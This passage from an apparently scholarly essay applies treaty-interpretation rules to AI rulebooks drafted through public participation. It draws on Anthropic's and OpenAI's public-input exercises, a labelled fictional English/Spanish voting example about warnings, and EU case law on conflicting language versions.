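Researchers would also need to find out whether the Vienna rules change models' answers. Some models would receive the treaty alone, others a general instruction to read it carefully, and others Articles 31 to 33 with an explanation. If the last two groups gave the same answers, the Vienna rules would have added nothing except better-sounding reasons. To test those reasons, researchers could remove the document that a model cited as decisive. If the model kept its answer and cited another document as decisive, it probably had not relied on the first.

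Researchers could supplement the invented disputes with real ones that a court decided after a model's training data ended. The International Court's 2026 opinion on the right to strike would suit models whose data ended before it, although many of the arguments were already public. Researchers should judge the models both by how often they agree with the Court and by how they handle the points that divided the judges.

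Finally, treaty lawyers would have to read the same files separately and answer the same questions. On the easy variations they would probably agree, and their answers could serve as a standard. On the hard ones it would be useful to compare how widely the lawyers differ with how widely the models do, and to check whether the models ever reach the readings that a minority of lawyers prefers. This would be expensive, because a lawyer might need a day to read one treaty file properly. Purushothama and colleagues could use an existing survey of laypeople who had each read a paragraph about insurance.

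## Applying the treaty rules to an AI rulebook made from public input

Some developers now ask the public what their AI rulebooks should contain. A rulebook made this way resembles a treaty in that many people with different views, and perhaps different languages, contribute to a single text. Whether Articles 31 to 33 can help interpret it depends on how those contributions became rules.

### Two exercises in public input

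In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public participation in technology, asked Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. The organizers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

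The researchers made many decisions between the votes and the finished rulebook. They had started the discussion with 21 statements of their own, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing rulebook. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals a rulebook could not carry out, such as a duty to report illegal activity, leaving 275 statements.

To choose among these, they used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two figures:

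GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other scores only 0.38, however large the first group is. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own rulebook. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would just miss it. They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

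Anthropic trained one model on the public rulebook and another on its own rulebook. The two scored about equally on language and mathematics tests, and the model trained on the public rulebook showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports an exercise that started from an existing rulebook, the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and gave reasons, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. Participants had to read English but could give their reasons in their native language.

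OpenAI also had a language model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time, and the differences were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a second automated process turned these differences into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

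Neither exercise had people vote on the same rule in two languages. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that language models could make this practical by translating between participants as they write and simplifying difficult language for those who need it. If a developer takes up the idea, its rulebook could soon have language versions that differ in meaning, as some treaties do.

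### A constructed example: "should" and "debe"

The company, the rule and the votes in this example are fictional. A developer invites 1,000 people to propose rules, 600 of them in English and 400 in Spanish. One participant writes in English that the assistant "should warn the user" about serious risks. Software translates this as "debe advertir al usuario". "Debe" normally expresses an obligation and is closer to "must", whereas a translator who wanted "should" would more often choose "debería". The votes are as follows:

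| | English: "should warn" | Spanish: "debe advertir" |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 552 | 320 |
| Disagree | 30 | 60 |
| Pass | 18 | 20 |
| Share agreeing | 92% | 80% |

If the developer treats the two languages as the two groups and borrows the cut-off from the 2023 exercise, the rule passes, because 0.92 × 0.80 is 0.736. Some months later an electrician tells the assistant that she works on live circuits, describes the danger of electric shock, and asks it to leave out the warnings. "Should" allows an exception for a good reason, but "debe" apparently does not. The six steps set out at the start give these results:

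1. *Authentic versions.* The developer published both versions without stating their status. By analogy with Article 33(2), only the English version then counts, so the assistant may omit the warning. That settles the matter on wording that the Spanish-speaking voters never approved. For the remaining steps, suppose that the developer had declared the versions equal.
2. *Ordinary meaning, context and purpose.* The two verbs differ in strength, much like "ought" and "doivent" in LaGrand. Another rule states that the assistant should not repeat what a user already knows, and its Spanish version has "debería". In a treaty this contrast would suggest that the drafters chose "debe" deliberately. Here two participants proposed the rules separately and software translated them, so the contrast proves little. The rulebook has no preamble, but the rule is evidently meant to protect people from dangers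 they may not know about. The interpreter now has a purpose but still two possible meanings.
3. *Later agreement, practice and other law.* The developer has posted a note calling warnings optional, and the assistant has often omitted them. Neither fact shows what the voters agreed. A consumer protection law might separately oblige the developer to warn its customers, but it would not show what the voters meant. This step adds nothing to the meaning.
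4. *Special meaning.* The developer shows that its software often translates "should" as "debe". That may explain the choice of word, but it does not prove that Spanish-speaking voters understood it in a weaker sense.
5. *Drafting record.* The interpreter may use the records to determine the meaning, because the doubt remains. They show that the English came first, which is evidence of what one participant meant. The totals do not help. Some of the 320 people who accepted "debe" might have preferred "debería", and some of the 60 who rejected it may have found it too strict. The larger English vote is irrelevant, since Article 33 does not favour the language with more speakers.
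6. *Reconciliation.* "Should" can express a duty, while "debe" can hardly express mere advice. The majority in the Young Loan arbitration would probably have chosen the strict duty, as the only meaning that fits both versions. The rule's purpose allows a less rigid result. To warn someone, or "advertir", is to make them aware of a danger, and the electrician has shown that she is aware of this one. The assistant may therefore leave out the warning about shock. It still has to mention a serious risk she has not mentioned, such as a safety recall of the part she is fitting.

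This answer is sensible and gives "debe" real force. But it relies on a purpose that no voter stated, and nobody voted on the exception. The developer could have asked the participants about users who already know the danger.

Rewording a rule for training can change it more than translating it into another language. Under the method of the 2023 exercise, the question might never have come up, because the researchers' template would have turned both versions into something like an instruction to choose the response that best warns the user. That wording contains neither "should" nor "must", and it has no exception for electricians.

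### Nobody accepted the finished text

A treaty interpreter looks for what the parties agreed, which assumes that there are parties and that they accepted the whole text. The participants in 2023 voted on separate statements, fewer than 40 each on average. Huang and colleagues do not describe any vote on the finished rulebook. The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but could not avoid some changes. One participant wanted "thoughtful and truthful answers" and another wanted information "in an honest manner". The merged rule included the phrase "the most thoughtful, truthful and honest manner", although neither participant had written "most".

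OpenAI's participants were further removed from the text, since they judged sample answers and a researcher or a model inferred the rules from their judgments. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check its final proposals with the participants and may have misread what they wanted.

Huang and colleagues defend their approach with the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure. This is a good reason to follow a rulebook, but it is less useful for deciding what an unclear word means, because people can take part in a fair procedure without forming a common understanding of the wording.

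A rule-maker could hold a final vote on the complete text in every language and accept that the participants might reject it. Showing people the rules is feasible, since OpenAI has also run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules. Few of 1,000 volunteers would read a long document carefully, so a smaller representative panel could read it for them. An interpreter could then ask what a reasonable member of the panel would have understood, much as the WTO's Appellate Body asked what the American schedule would have meant to other negotiators.

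### Votes instead of bargains

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the 2023 process as a kind of majority rule. That is slightly unfair, because the group-aware consensus score prevents a large group from simply outvoting a small one. But the score only measures how people react to wording that is already fixed.

Diplomats also vote, as they did to adopt Article 31 at the Vienna conference, but they can bargain first. One delegation can accept "must" in return for an exception that another delegation dislikes. A state that is unhappy with the result can then decline to join the treaty. People who dislike an AI rulebook can only stop using the product, and they may still have to deal with organisations that use it.

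A treaty reader may also assume that the clauses fit together when using one to interpret another, because the same delegations bargained over them and accepted them as a package. In the 2023 exercise, however, the researchers included each principle independently and left conflicts for the model to resolve. OpenAI's participants likewise judged each kind of behaviour without weighing it against others. In the example, nobody had decided whether the rule on warnings or the rule against repetition should give way.

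The remedy is to show participants the conflicting rules together, with a few concrete cases, and let them discuss which should give way. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that each extra participant would add little cost, because models can summarise thousands of contributions and identify areas of agreement. It also says that models should help people reach conclusions without deciding for them. That limit is hard to keep, because software that suggests compromises influences which ones people consider. Participants should therefore also be able to propose their own compromises and see the suggestions they did not adopt.

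### What the records can prove

Huang and colleagues published the anonymised contributions and their code, and showed how they merged the statements. Many treaties have a poorer drafting record. But preparatory work helps a treaty interpreter mainly because the people who argued over the wording later agreed on it. Polis votes come without reasons, and the notes on merging statements record the researchers' thinking rather than the voters'.

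OpenAI did collect reasons, but they were reasons for preferring one sample answer over another. OpenAI writes that during the internal review it also had access to the "gold-standard intended interpretation" of the Model Spec, presumably from the people responsible for the document. Treaty interpreters lack such a source. Asking those people makes obvious sense when a company writes its own rulebook. But if the public supplies the rules, the company is closer to an editor, and its intentions are weak evidence of what voters approved.

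*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) outlines a system that would keep a much better record. It would store every contribution with its time and author, link each clause of a draft to the contributions behind it, and log reviews and votes. It would also monitor translation quality in discussions held in several languages. In the example, someone checking that record before the vote could have seen that "debe" came from the software and corrected it.

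Even a perfect log would not show why people agreed. A rule-maker could attach a short explanatory note to each rule and have participants vote on the two together. The note would then resemble context under Article 31(2), which an interpreter considers from the start, rather than preparatory work. The ballot would have to make clear that the note is a guide to reading the final rules. Otherwise the note might not count as context, just as the Scheduling Guidelines did not in the gambling dispute.

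### Equal versions and the cost of comparing them

The Spanish rule in the example is not inferior merely because it came from a translation. As Prieto Ramos and Pacho Aljanati note, multilingual legal texts are mostly products of translation, and the law still treats their official versions as equally authentic. No one has decided to give the Spanish rule that status.

The rule-maker has two main options. It can make one version authentic and call the rest translations, which *Multilingualism and Multijuralism Assets of EU Legislation and Adjudication* calls the "weak" form of multilingualism. A developer that made the English version authentic would have to tell Spanish speakers, before they voted, that the English wording would prevail. The rule-maker can instead make every version equal, the "strong" form. An interpreter can then use each version to clarify the others, but someone has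 to compare them. Equal versions of European laws quite often differ in meaning, which Schilling (2010), in *Beyond Multilingualism*, blames on translators' mistakes and politicians' ruses.

European Union law shows how heavy that task can become. In 1982 the Court of Justice ruled that a country's highest courts may decide a question of European law without referring it to the Court only if the answer is obvious and they are convinced that courts in other member states would find it equally obvious. The judgment, *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita*, adds that all language versions are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them. The Union had seven official languages then and has 24 now. With 24 versions there are 276 pairs to compare for each provision, or more than 26,000 for a rulebook of 95 ideas. The Court's own translation service has to cover 552 combinations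 of source and target language and usually needs up to 20 working days to translate a request from a national court (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023).

The Court reduced the burden in its 2021 *Consorzio Italian Management* judgment. It repeated that no single language version may override the others, but held that a national court need not examine all of them. The national court must bear in mind the divergences it knows about, especially verified ones that the parties point out. In *The duty to compare language versions of EU law*, Van der Jeught (2026) thinks the judgments still leave ordinary people unsure whether they may rely on the version in their own language.

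His examples support this. A Dutch farmer named Endendijk tied up his calves with rope. The Dutch version of the relevant rule referred to chains, while the English, French, German and Italian versions used general words for a tether. In 2008 the Court of Justice read the rule in line with the other versions, so the Dutch court had to find him guilty, although it imposed no penalty because he had acted in good faith. The Union corrected the Dutch text only in 2015. In the second example, two Romanian companies qualified for small state subsidies because a translator had mistakenly turned "less than three years" into "at least three years". In October 2025 the Court held that the later correction applied from the beginning, but that the companies could keep the money because the Romanian wording was clear and gave them no reason to check other versions.

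The 2021 rule would not be enough for an AI rulebook. In court, a party whose case depends on a difference between versions will usually point it out. A user asking an assistant about wiring sees only one version, and no opposing party is there to point out a difference. The developer should therefore compare all versions before the vote. Language models could do much of this cheaply, but speakers of each language would have to check the results because the models are not equally reliable in every language. The developer should also publish any difference it finds later and follow the Romanian judgment in protecting people who relied on a clear rule in their own language. A Spanish-speaking user who relied on "debe" would then have a fair complaint if the assistant had left out a warning she needed. The developer could correct the Spanish for the future, but should not tell her that she ought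 to have read the English.

### Who may settle the meaning later

States that are party to a treaty can agree on what it means at any time. The participants in a public exercise disperse afterwards and no one has the right to reconvene them, but the developer remains involved. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes an evolving document with a process for changing individual rules in response to experience and feedback. The International Law Commission took care to separate interpreting a treaty from amending it, but the distinction matters little in practice if one company may do both. A developer that disliked the strict reading of "debe" could get the same result by publishing a clarification or by changing the word.

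The developer cannot treat a lack of complaints as agreement either, because most participants would never hear of the change. The developer also controls every version of the text, as the Crown's agents did at Waitangi.

A developer has reasons to keep some control over the rules. OpenAI's reviewers considered dangers that participants could not see from individual prompts, for example that a permissive rule might allow mass manipulation. A company that discovers a serious risk may have to change a rule within hours.

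A rule-maker could allow for this by setting up a standing panel with speakers of every language of the rulebook. The panel would adopt interpretations by recorded vote, and the developer would have to follow them. If a proposed meaning did not fit the wording, the change would go back to a public vote. The developer could act alone in an emergency if it gave reasons and the panel reviewed the change within a fixed time. In the example, the panel could decide whether the assistant must warn someone who has just described the danger herself.

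This would come close to a subsequent agreement, but the panel's members would change over the years, whereas a state remains a party to its treaties when its government changes. A panel with new members would have authority over the old rules only if the original participants had granted it, so the first public vote would have to cover the panel's powers as well as the rules.
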